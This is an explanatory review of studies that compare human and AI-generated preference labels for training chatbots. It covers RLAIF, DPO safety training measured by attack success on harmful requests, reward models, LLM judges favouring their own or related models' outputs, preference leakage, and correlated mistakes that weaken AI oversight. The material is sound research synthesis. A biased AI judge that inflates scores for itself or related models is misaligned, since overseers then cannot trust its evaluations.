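Developers care about the chatbot that training produces, which agreement rates and bias audits of the labels don't measure. To test whether the source of the labels affects that chatbot, researchers can train on the same pairs of answers twice, once with human labels and once with a chatbot's, and compare the two policies. The best-known test of this kind is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), in which human raters judged the results.

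### Google's side-by-side test

Lee and colleagues chose three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless replies to risky requests. Each task already had a public set of human comparisons, about 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. The team had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabel the same pairs of answers.

PaLM 2 L received a definition of a good summary, the post and two candidate summaries, and generated an explanation of which summary was better. The program then added this explanation to the prompt, computed a soft label from the model's probabilities of answering "1" or "2", and averaged the labels from both orders of the summaries.

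For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the soft labels. Both started from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. The team then used each reward model to train a policy, also a PaLM 2 XS, with a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning.

Raters ranked the policies' answers from best to worst, without ties. Across all its comparisons, the study used about 2,000 sets of answers, each rated by three people.

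| Raters' preference | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy over the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human-label policy over the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI-label policy over human-label policy | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two trained policies in this table is statistically significant. On the third task, raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They rated 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label policy's and 88% of the AI-label policy's. Training on AI labels instead of human labels therefore halved the share of harmful replies, from 24% to 12%. But this measure doesn't account for usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

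Both trained policies beat the baseline in summarization partly because they wrote longer summaries. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, while the human-label policy's averaged 161 and the AI-label policy's 164. Lee and colleagues estimated how relative length affects the chance of winning, then calculated the win rates for summaries of equal length. The AI-label policy's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59% and the human-label policy's from 73% to 61%, so each lost more than half of its lead over an even 50%. The correction was small in helpful dialogue, where both policies ended at 61%. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy improved meaningfully on the baseline after the correction.

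### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on synthetic labels were worse at predicting human choices on pairs kept out of training. They matched 74.2% of choices between summaries, compared with 79.3% for the models trained on human labels. The figures were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmlessness. By this test alone, human labels were the better choice for all three tasks, but raters saw no difference between the policies on two of them and preferred the policy trained with synthetic labels on the third.

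The test favoured the human labels because its answers came from the same annotation projects as the training data. UltraRM's human labels had the same advantage.

In a smaller experiment, the less accurate of two reward models produced the policy that raters preferred. The team labelled the summaries once with a one-line instruction and once with detailed criteria and written reasoning. The reward model trained on the first set of labels matched 77.9% of held-out human choices, and the one trained on the second set matched 74.2%. Raters preferred the second model's policy to the first's 59% of the time.

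The labeller's agreement with people did not reliably predict the policy's win rate either. Agreement rose with model size, from 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS to 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Although PaLM 2 XS agreed with people about 15 points less often than PaLM 2 L, the policy trained with its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with PaLM 2 L's labels. The detailed instructions, by contrast, raised agreement by only two points and the win rate against the baseline by four, from 63% to 67%. Such small gaps deserve little weight, because the labelling recipe that scored 67% here had scored 71% in the main comparison.

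The smallest labeller's errors may have done little harm to the reward model because many were close to random. When the two answers swapped places, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Averaging over both orders cancels most of this preference for a position. The reward model trained on the resulting labels matched 66.4% of human choices, compared with 62.7% for the labeller itself. This is consistent with random errors averaging out, although the two figures come from different samples.

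Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with earlier estimates that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the same dataset. The comparison favours the labeller because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, whereas the human figure covers the whole dataset, including pairs where the choice was close.

### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the labeller scores each answer from 1 to 10 as the policy writes it. The program does not take the single most likely score but averages all ten by their probabilities:

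score = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the labeller gives a probability of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1. The program then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

Direct RLAIF uses a language model's scores as the reward instead of training a reward model on its labels. In summarization, with PaLM 2 XS as the scorer, the direct policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy that used a reward model trained on the same model's labels. When raters compared the two policies, they preferred the direct one 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the scorer and the starting policy were the same model.

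Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because no information is lost in training a reward model and because the scorer cannot become outdated as the policy changes. Avoiding position bias may also have helped, since the labeller scores one answer at a time. The experiment changed all three together, so their separate effects are unknown. Direct scoring also requires a call to the labeller for every answer during training, and the team used the small model to keep this practical.

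### What a 2023 study of small models can still show

Lee and colleagues first released the study in 2023, and its models are far weaker than today's. The design is still sound, because the pairs and the training method stayed the same when the labels changed, and people judged the results. The study is good evidence that a chatbot's labels can replace crowd workers' labels on short tasks without a large loss, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed. If one comparison used 500 prompts with one rating each, a result of 50% would be uncertain by about four points either way.

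The result is harder to extend to strong policies because their answers differ less in quality, so a labeller's bias can have more influence on which answer is preferred. Raters could also check a two-line summary by reading the post, but they cannot check a long program or a legal opinion so easily. Lee and colleagues say that trained experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

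The study also did not test much heavier optimization, where AlpacaFarm found that human labels and labels from a single GPT-4 prompt had different effects. The team picked each final policy from four high-scoring candidates, using an off-the-shelf language model's judgements and reading a dozen examples themselves. If that model's preferences resembled the AI labeller's, the selection may have slightly favoured the AI-label policy.

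### Whether imitation would have worked as well

A developer can also have a strong chatbot write answers and train the policy to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI labels improve the policy beyond this step. They suspected that many reported gains arose because, in popular datasets, GPT-3.5 had written the example answers but the stronger GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

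They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The standard recipe had three steps:

1. Train the base model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. More examples than this improved it very little.
2. For the other prompts, pair GPT-3.5's answer with the model's own and have GPT-4 choose the better one.
3. Train the model on these labels with DPO.

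The alternative was to train the base model in a single step to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged both versions on AlpacaEval, with the same instructions it had used for labelling.

The three-step recipe beat imitation of GPT-3.5, usually by more than ten percentage points, but imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat the recipe for every base model. When GPT-4's answers replaced GPT-3.5's in the recipe, the labels added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude took over all of GPT-4's roles. Sharma and colleagues had expected the models trained with the labels to do better, because they were trained directly on the judge's preferences. However, GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own, which would help the models trained to imitate it.

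Sharma and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible answers that may explain this result. A teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th. The student improved after training on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labelled by their true quality. It still did worse than a student that copied the teacher, because the pairs contained almost no excellent answers to reward. Training on the labels could have made it better than the teacher only if some of its own answers had been better than the teacher's.

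The base model also mattered more than the source of the answers in the pairs. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

This criticism weakens the 71% in Google's study more than the 50%. Imitating PaLM 2 L's summaries might also have produced a large gain over the baseline, which Lee and colleagues did not test, but human and synthetic labels would still have done equally well against each other. The direct RLAIF result also limits the criticism, because a model with no stronger teacher improved by using its own scores, according to human judges.

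Imitation also seems to lose its advantage when the starting model is already good, since it lowered Olmo 3's benchmark average, whereas DPO raised it.

Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human labels. Most people can judge a detailed answer more easily than they can write one, so crowd workers can choose better answers than they could write themselves. A chatbot has less reason to compare answers instead of writing one, and reading two long answers can take more compute than producing one.

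### When the two answers come from different models

Sharma and colleagues paired the teacher's answers with the policy's own because this worked better than pairing two of the policy's answers. The same approach can fail badly in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same 10,000 safety prompts throughout and varied which models wrote the answers. They trained six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, then tested each on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the reply got a 5. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the six models, where lower is better.

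| Preferred and rejected answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Best and worst of the policy's own answers, chosen by a reward model | 14% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% |
| Original dataset's pairs, labelled by people | 26% |
| Best and worst from six small models, chosen by a reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the policy's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer over the policy's own | 55% |
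| An answer people had preferred over the policy's own | 57% |

The last recipe, which used answers that people had approved, was the least safe. In all three of the worst recipes, the preferred answer always came from one source and the rejected answer from another. A policy can then lower its training loss by learning to tell the sources apart, without learning anything about safety. In support of this explanation, a simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost perfectly, and the training loss on those pairs fell close to zero within the first few steps.

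Wang and colleagues could not find the cue. Attacks on one model succeeded 51% of the time with human-approved answers. The rate was 49% after they equalized the average length of the two answers, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt.

The middle rows matter most for choosing between human and synthetic labels. Human-labelled pairs did about as well as pairs a reward model picked from a mixed pool. With only 100 requests per model, the differences between 22%, 26% and 28% are not clear, and they may not come from the labels alone because the answers also differed. The policy's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models.

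The recipes made almost no difference on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The original labels in that comparison came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings, although Wang and colleagues describe them as human. The general tests therefore do not compare synthetic labels with human ones.

### Prompted chatbots and trained reward models

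A developer can ask a chatbot to judge responses as needed, or train a reward model on labels collected beforehand. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared both options using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the model without further training matched the label 67.75% of the time when it reasoned in writing first and 52.25% when it answered at once. Reward models trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs matched it 73% to 74% of the time.

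The paper presents this as a shortfall in matching human preferences, but the target labels again came from GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that a small chatbot predicts GPT-4's choices less well than a model trained on those choices, but not that people's labels are better than a chatbot's.

The same study gives stronger evidence that a trained reward model can fail outside its training data. Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs, the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached about 94% accuracy and the untrained chatbot 68.8%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate test, the reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, while the untrained chatbot scored 76.6%.

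Their proposed remedy trains the chatbot to reach the right label by reasoning. The chatbot writes several explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the program sorts them by whether the verdict matches the label. DPO then makes the successful explanations more likely relative to the failed ones. Trained on UltraInteract, the chatbot scored 90.2% on held-out pairs and 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Trained on UltraFeedback, it matched the ordinary reward models on their own data, at 73.9%, and scored 81.9% on RewardBench overall, against 77.8% for the untrained chatbot. Training the chatbot only to imitate the successful explanations brought almost no improvement on UltraFeedback.

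NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on human labels. The company collected 10,000 examples, called HelpSteer2, that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It replaced the last layer of its 340-billion-parameter language model with one that predicts these five scores, and used a weighted sum of them as the reward. NVIDIA reports that this design separated real helpfulness from length better than a reward model trained on pairs of responses.

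NVIDIA at first used a prompted chatbot to label synthetic pairs, keeping only those where it gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the chatbot was right 54% of the time and the new reward model was right 87% of the time. The company then switched to the reward model for labelling.

The size of this gap depends on the chatbot. In the same category, three versions of GPT-4 scored between 70% and 75%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81%. The reward model was also built on an unusually large base model, so its performance is not due to the human labels alone. On the older preference datasets that RewardBench includes, the reward model scored 67.4%, below the GPT-4 versions' 70.9% to 73.6%. NVIDIA says this is because it had not trained on data from those sources.

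NVIDIA then used the reward model to build about 160,000 pairs for DPO and 300,000 for a later stage. Where a problem had a known solution, it checked answers directly. Ten thousand human examples therefore influenced hundreds of thousands of synthetic labels. In total, the company used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to turn its base model into a chatbot, and more than 98% of the data for that process was synthetic.

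### Synthetic pairs against HelpSteer2

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained Llama 3 70B to judge pairs of responses without human preference labels or chatbot ratings. They labelled each pair according to how they had constructed it. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset as the human-labelled comparison for this fully synthetic method.

A language model wrote a normal answer to each of 20,582 reasoning prompts that people had sent to chatbots. For each prompt, it then invented a similar but different question and wrote a good answer to that one. If the prompt asked why the Moon always shows the same face, the second question might be why the Moon has phases. A good explanation of phases is fluent and plausible but does not answer the original question, so the method marks it as the worse answer.

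The judge in training then explained its choice up to 15 times for each pair. The program discarded explanations that reached the wrong verdict, kept one correct explanation per pair, and trained the original Llama model on these. The improved judge produced the explanations for the next round. When the team instead asked the language model directly for a bad answer, the trained judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, about three points lower than when the bad answer came from an altered question.

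The team ran the same rounds of training with HelpSteer2, treating the answer with the higher weighted score as the better one. The score gives extra weight to correctness and subtracts points for verbosity. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs judged correctly. The untrained model scored 75.4%.

| Round | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
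| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | – |

Training on human labels gave better results at first, but training on synthetic pairs overtook it in the third round. The often-quoted comparison of 88.3% with 85.6% is between five rounds of training on synthetic pairs and one round on human labels. When both are trained repeatedly, synthetic pairs lead by 1.3 points. An ordinary reward model that NVIDIA had trained on HelpSteer2 from the same Llama model scored 88.8%, slightly higher than either.

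The two versions had different strengths that the averages don't show. After their final rounds, the synthetic version scored higher on hard chat questions (84.2% to 77.2%), and the human-labelled version scored higher on reasoning (85.1% to 81.0%). The choice of prompts also had a large effect. Training on human labels for harmlessness raised the safety score from 69.2% to 87.0% but lowered the hard chat score from 58.9% to 55.4%.

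The synthetic judge improved much less in agreement with human votes. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, its agreement rose from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after five rounds, while its RewardBench score rose by 12.9 points. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, which people labelled, its agreement rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The constructed pairs seem to have trained the judge to detect answers that miss the question, whereas human votes on MT-Bench may depend more on smaller differences between answers that are both on topic. People also disagree with one another in their votes, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

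### Mixing the two kinds of label

Pooling human and synthetic labels has brought little benefit. Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on both. The policy trained with it beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, and raters showed no preference between the two. They suggest that it might work better to use synthetic labels early in training, then human labels on the improved policy's answers.

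Wang and colleagues at Meta tried five mixtures of synthetic pairs and HelpSteer2 in a single round of training. RewardBench scores ranged from 83.3% to 85.8%, with no consistent trend as the share of human labels rose. The two best mixtures, one mostly human and the other mostly synthetic, beat HelpSteer2 alone by only 0.2 points.

Human labels may be more useful for checking and guiding a labeller model than as extra training pairs. The most detailed test of this idea is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI. The project gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections, many with synthetic labels of unknown quality, and tried to find and correct the bad labels.

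In the first stage, people and chatbots worked through about a million pairs over eight rounds. For each pair, a language model noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators used these notes to check a small portion, called the gold set. Chatbots labelled the larger silver set.

In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. It then looked for new pairs resembling those the model had judged badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

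k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

Each wrong prediction led to eight new pairs, a correct one with low confidence (p = 0.6) led to four, and a correct one with high confidence (p = 0.95) led to one. Several chatbots voted on the label for each new pair. Their prompts included similar examples from the gold set, so that human decisions guided the synthetic labels.

In the second stage, the team scaled up the labelling without people. They kept existing labels that the best reward model agreed with and sent the rest to the chatbots. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also filtered the data, leaving about 26 million pairs. The other 14 million were also useful after the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

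The main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. On the benchmark made up of the Arena votes, the new model matched 77.3% of the votes, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched about 67%. If none of those votes were in its training data, disagreement among voters did not limit the chatbots to 67%.

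Liu and colleagues repeated one round of the first stage in several versions to see which part of the process was responsible. Filtering by chatbots alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and giving the chatbots similar human-checked examples added another 0.9. Filtering by people instead raised the score by 2.3 points. In a longer test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the small starting set.

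The annotators had a lot of help, so these figures make a weaker case for human labels than they appear to. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code, and they could consult leading chatbots as long as they made the final decision. A further experiment varied the help they received.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
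| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the language model's notes on the pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search, chatbots and the full rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

People working only from the text added 0.4 points, little more than chatbots did alone. The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, because each version used a different set of pairs and the team had already found differences of up to 0.6 points between those sets. The gain of 3.2 points is much too large to be explained that way. It seems to come from careful checking with good tools, and a labeller model that can search and run code might achieve some of the same gain. Liu and colleagues also note that the chatbots they used may have been weak judges, a limitation that newer models could reduce.

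### Who judged the results

Most of these studies did not ask people to compare the finished policies.

| Study | What decided the result |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human raters, three for each set of answers |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude, whichever had supplied the labels |
| Wang and colleagues, *More is Less* | GPT-4o for safety, answer keys for general skills |
| Mahan and colleagues | Held-out dataset labels and RewardBench |
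| NVIDIA, reward model against chatbot | RewardBench |
| Wang and colleagues, *Self-Taught Evaluators* | RewardBench, and existing human labels from MT-Bench and HelpSteer2 |
| Liu and colleagues, tests of each filtering step | Averages over reward model benchmarks |

Among these comparisons, only Google's used human raters to judge policies trained on each kind of label. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as labeller and judge, so their results measure success by that model's standards. The benchmark studies scored reward models on answers written in advance, not on those a policy writes during training. Such scores may not predict how good the resulting policy will be. In Google's summarization experiment, the reward model that was 3.7 points more accurate on held-out pairs produced the policy that raters liked less.

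## What happens when related models write, rate and examine

Training is circular when the models that write the answers, label them and judge the result share mistakes. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and then judged the results, so a policy could learn GPT-4's mistaken preferences and then be scored higher for them. Different models can also share mistakes, for example if they are two versions from one company, or come from two companies but learned from the same web pages.

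### One mistake, followed round the circle

In the case of the earlier prompt about the Moon, suppose that an invented chatbot called Alder has learned the common error that people on Earth can only ever see exactly half of the Moon's surface. In fact the Moon appears to rock slightly as it orbits, so about 59% of its surface comes into view over time. A developer trains a new policy with Alder's help and uses Alder Mini, a smaller model from the same company, to judge it.

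1. **Writing.** Alder writes four answers. Three say "exactly half", and one happens to mention the rocking. Nobody checks the facts.
2. **Labelling.** Alder compares the answers and marks the correct one down as inaccurate. It gives the same label when asked again, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong.
3. **Training the reward model.** The reward model learns that mentioning the rocking lowers the score. The developer tests it on held-out pairs, but Alder labelled those too, so its accuracy looks excellent.
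4. **Training the policy.** The policy stops mentioning the rocking. Its reward rises, as the developer hoped.
5. **Judging.** Alder Mini makes the same mistake as Alder, and prefers the new policy's answers to the old one's.

The policy may have improved, for example by learning to explain things more simply. But the reported gain also includes credit for a false statement, and none of the developer's five steps can separate that credit from any real improvement. Many human raters would also miss the error, but they would be less likely to penalise the correct answer every time, and one astronomer among them could expose the mistake.

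### Whether models favour their own text

At the labelling step, Alder compared answers it had written itself. If the set had included another model's answer, Alder might have favoured its own. The best-known evidence for this self-preference is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The study took 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise them too. Each model then compared its own summary with another, without being told who wrote which. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written.

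GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do the same using 500 examples, both recognized their own text more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own text rose and fell with their ability to recognize it. When the team labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but showed no clear change on the other.

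The team also argued that the judges' scores reveal self-preference without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than Llama's, and Llama gives its own 60%. The figures add up to 130%, but would add up to 100% if the judges agreed. However, the total can also exceed 100% without favouritism. If GPT-4's summaries really are better and Llama is guessing, the figures might be 70% and 50%. Llama was close to guessing, since it reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places.

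To separate favouritism from merit, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have verifiable answers. They looked at pairs in which only the judge or only the other model was correct. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer over the correct one 86% of the time.

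Both figures could come from a judge that almost entirely ignores the other answer. Suppose a strong model is right in 192 of 200 such pairs. If it picks its own answer in all 192, and in seven of the eight it got wrong, 96% of its picks for itself are correct. Its labels look accurate on average, but they are nearly useless for finding its own mistakes, the ones a developer would most like to remove from a policy.

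A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

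The table gives some of their results, with the excess in percentage points.

| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47% | −23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21% | −4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39% | +7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | +23 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found in earlier set-ups exceeded the control. The effect Panickssery and colleagues found in summaries disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were worse. Some large models still clearly preferred their own output, particularly on factual questions. Chen and colleagues had reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but with the control in place, it did so for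 some models and had the opposite effect on others.

The control corrects the explanation for these errors but not the labels. If Alder approves "exactly half" equally often no matter who wrote it, its excess is zero, but a reward model trained on its labels still learns the mistake.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether hiding authors' names stops models from favouring their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

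*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, tested eight judges on written medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. The studies' different results make sense if most of the preference comes from the text itself. A model tends to write answers whose substance and style it would also rate highly, and hiding its name changes neither. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. That link would also explain family preference, because text from a related model is presumably easy to predict.

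### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model whose training data came from the judge or one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured how much this inflates evaluation scores. They define three kinds of relatedness between the model that makes the training data and the judge:

- **Same model.** One chatbot does both jobs.
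- **Inheritance.** A developer made one of them by training the other further, or by training a model on the other's output.
- **Same family.** They are different versions or sizes from one line of models, such as GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, then learned to imitate each set of answers. The three chatbots compared the trained copies on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

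For two chatbots i and j, the leakage score is

score = ½ · [(W_i − A_i)/A_i + (W_j − A_j)/A_j]

Here W_i is the win rate that chatbot i gives its own student, and A_i is the average of the win rates that the two chatbots give that student. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, and so gave its own 63.2%. The averages are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's, which gives

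score = ½ · [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = ½ · [0.199 + 0.169] = 18.4%

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 55.1 − 36.8, or about 18 points. It does not show which judge is biased, and it cannot detect a bias that both judges share. If GPT-4o and Gemini both rewarded "exactly half", they would agree and the score would be zero.

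Averaged over the two benchmarks, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen, which could mean that neither model favoured its own student or that the two models have similar preferences.

The team varied the relationship and the training method using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

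| How the training data relates to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series wrote them | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
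| A model from a different series in the family wrote them | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled pairs for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt, with no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The DPO row is the closest to training on synthetic labels, and its score of 5.2% is less than a quarter of the score for imitation. In that test, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the chatbots only chose between pairs. Li and colleagues credit DPO for the lower score, but the chatbots' contribution also changed, from whole answers, which carry their author's tone and layout, to labels that record only which of two answers won. Training on GPT-4o's answers with DPO might therefore produce a score above 5.2%.

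They did not test a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, which can magnify a small bias in the labels. The low score for different series also needs careful interpretation, because the judges in that comparison were the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If their verdicts were noisier, the gap between them would shrink regardless of which models they favoured.

Leakage rose steadily with the share of the related chatbot's answers in the training data, and no share was small enough to be clearly safe. Small students usually showed more leakage than large ones. Leakage did not depend on judges recognizing their students' answers, which they identified no better than chance. However, a simple text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did contain traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers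 to remove either style or formatting roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%.

The evidence that people did not see the same gains is limited. Three annotators compared students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini was strongly biased towards its students, GPT-4o less so and Llama least. A win rate from 100 questions is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. They also collected existing human judgements on pairs that included a known student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Where GPT-4 disagreed with people, its errors favoured the related model by 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not help (18.3), but adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set cut the figure to 7.3.

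On public leaderboards, three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 judges, than on the human-voted LMArena, though three models are too few to establish much. These comparisons show that related judges exaggerate a student's advantage over rivals, but the student may still have improved. Using an unrelated judge would be an easy way for Alder's developer to guard against this inflation.

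### Shared mistakes and several labellers

Changing to another company's judge helps only if the two companies' models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. Like the earlier agreement rates, CAPA corrects for chance, but here chance means the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies as the two being compared.

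Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to every option. Expected agreement on questions with k options is

expected = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The second term is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If two models each score 80% on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA score is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

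Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Even after accounting for accuracy, judges marked more answers from similar models as correct (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65), and this was not limited to models from the same family.

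The team then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. On multiple-choice questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This correlation doesn't show why the mistakes converge, and because the models date from 2024, it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

Such convergence weakens the case for using several labellers. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of pairs and a majority of eleven on only 1.2%. Now suppose all the labellers are wrong on the same tenth of the pairs, such as those where one answer mentions the Moon's rocking, and their remaining errors are independent. A majority of three is then wrong on 13.1% of pairs and a majority of eleven on 10%, and adding more labellers cannot bring the rate below 10%.

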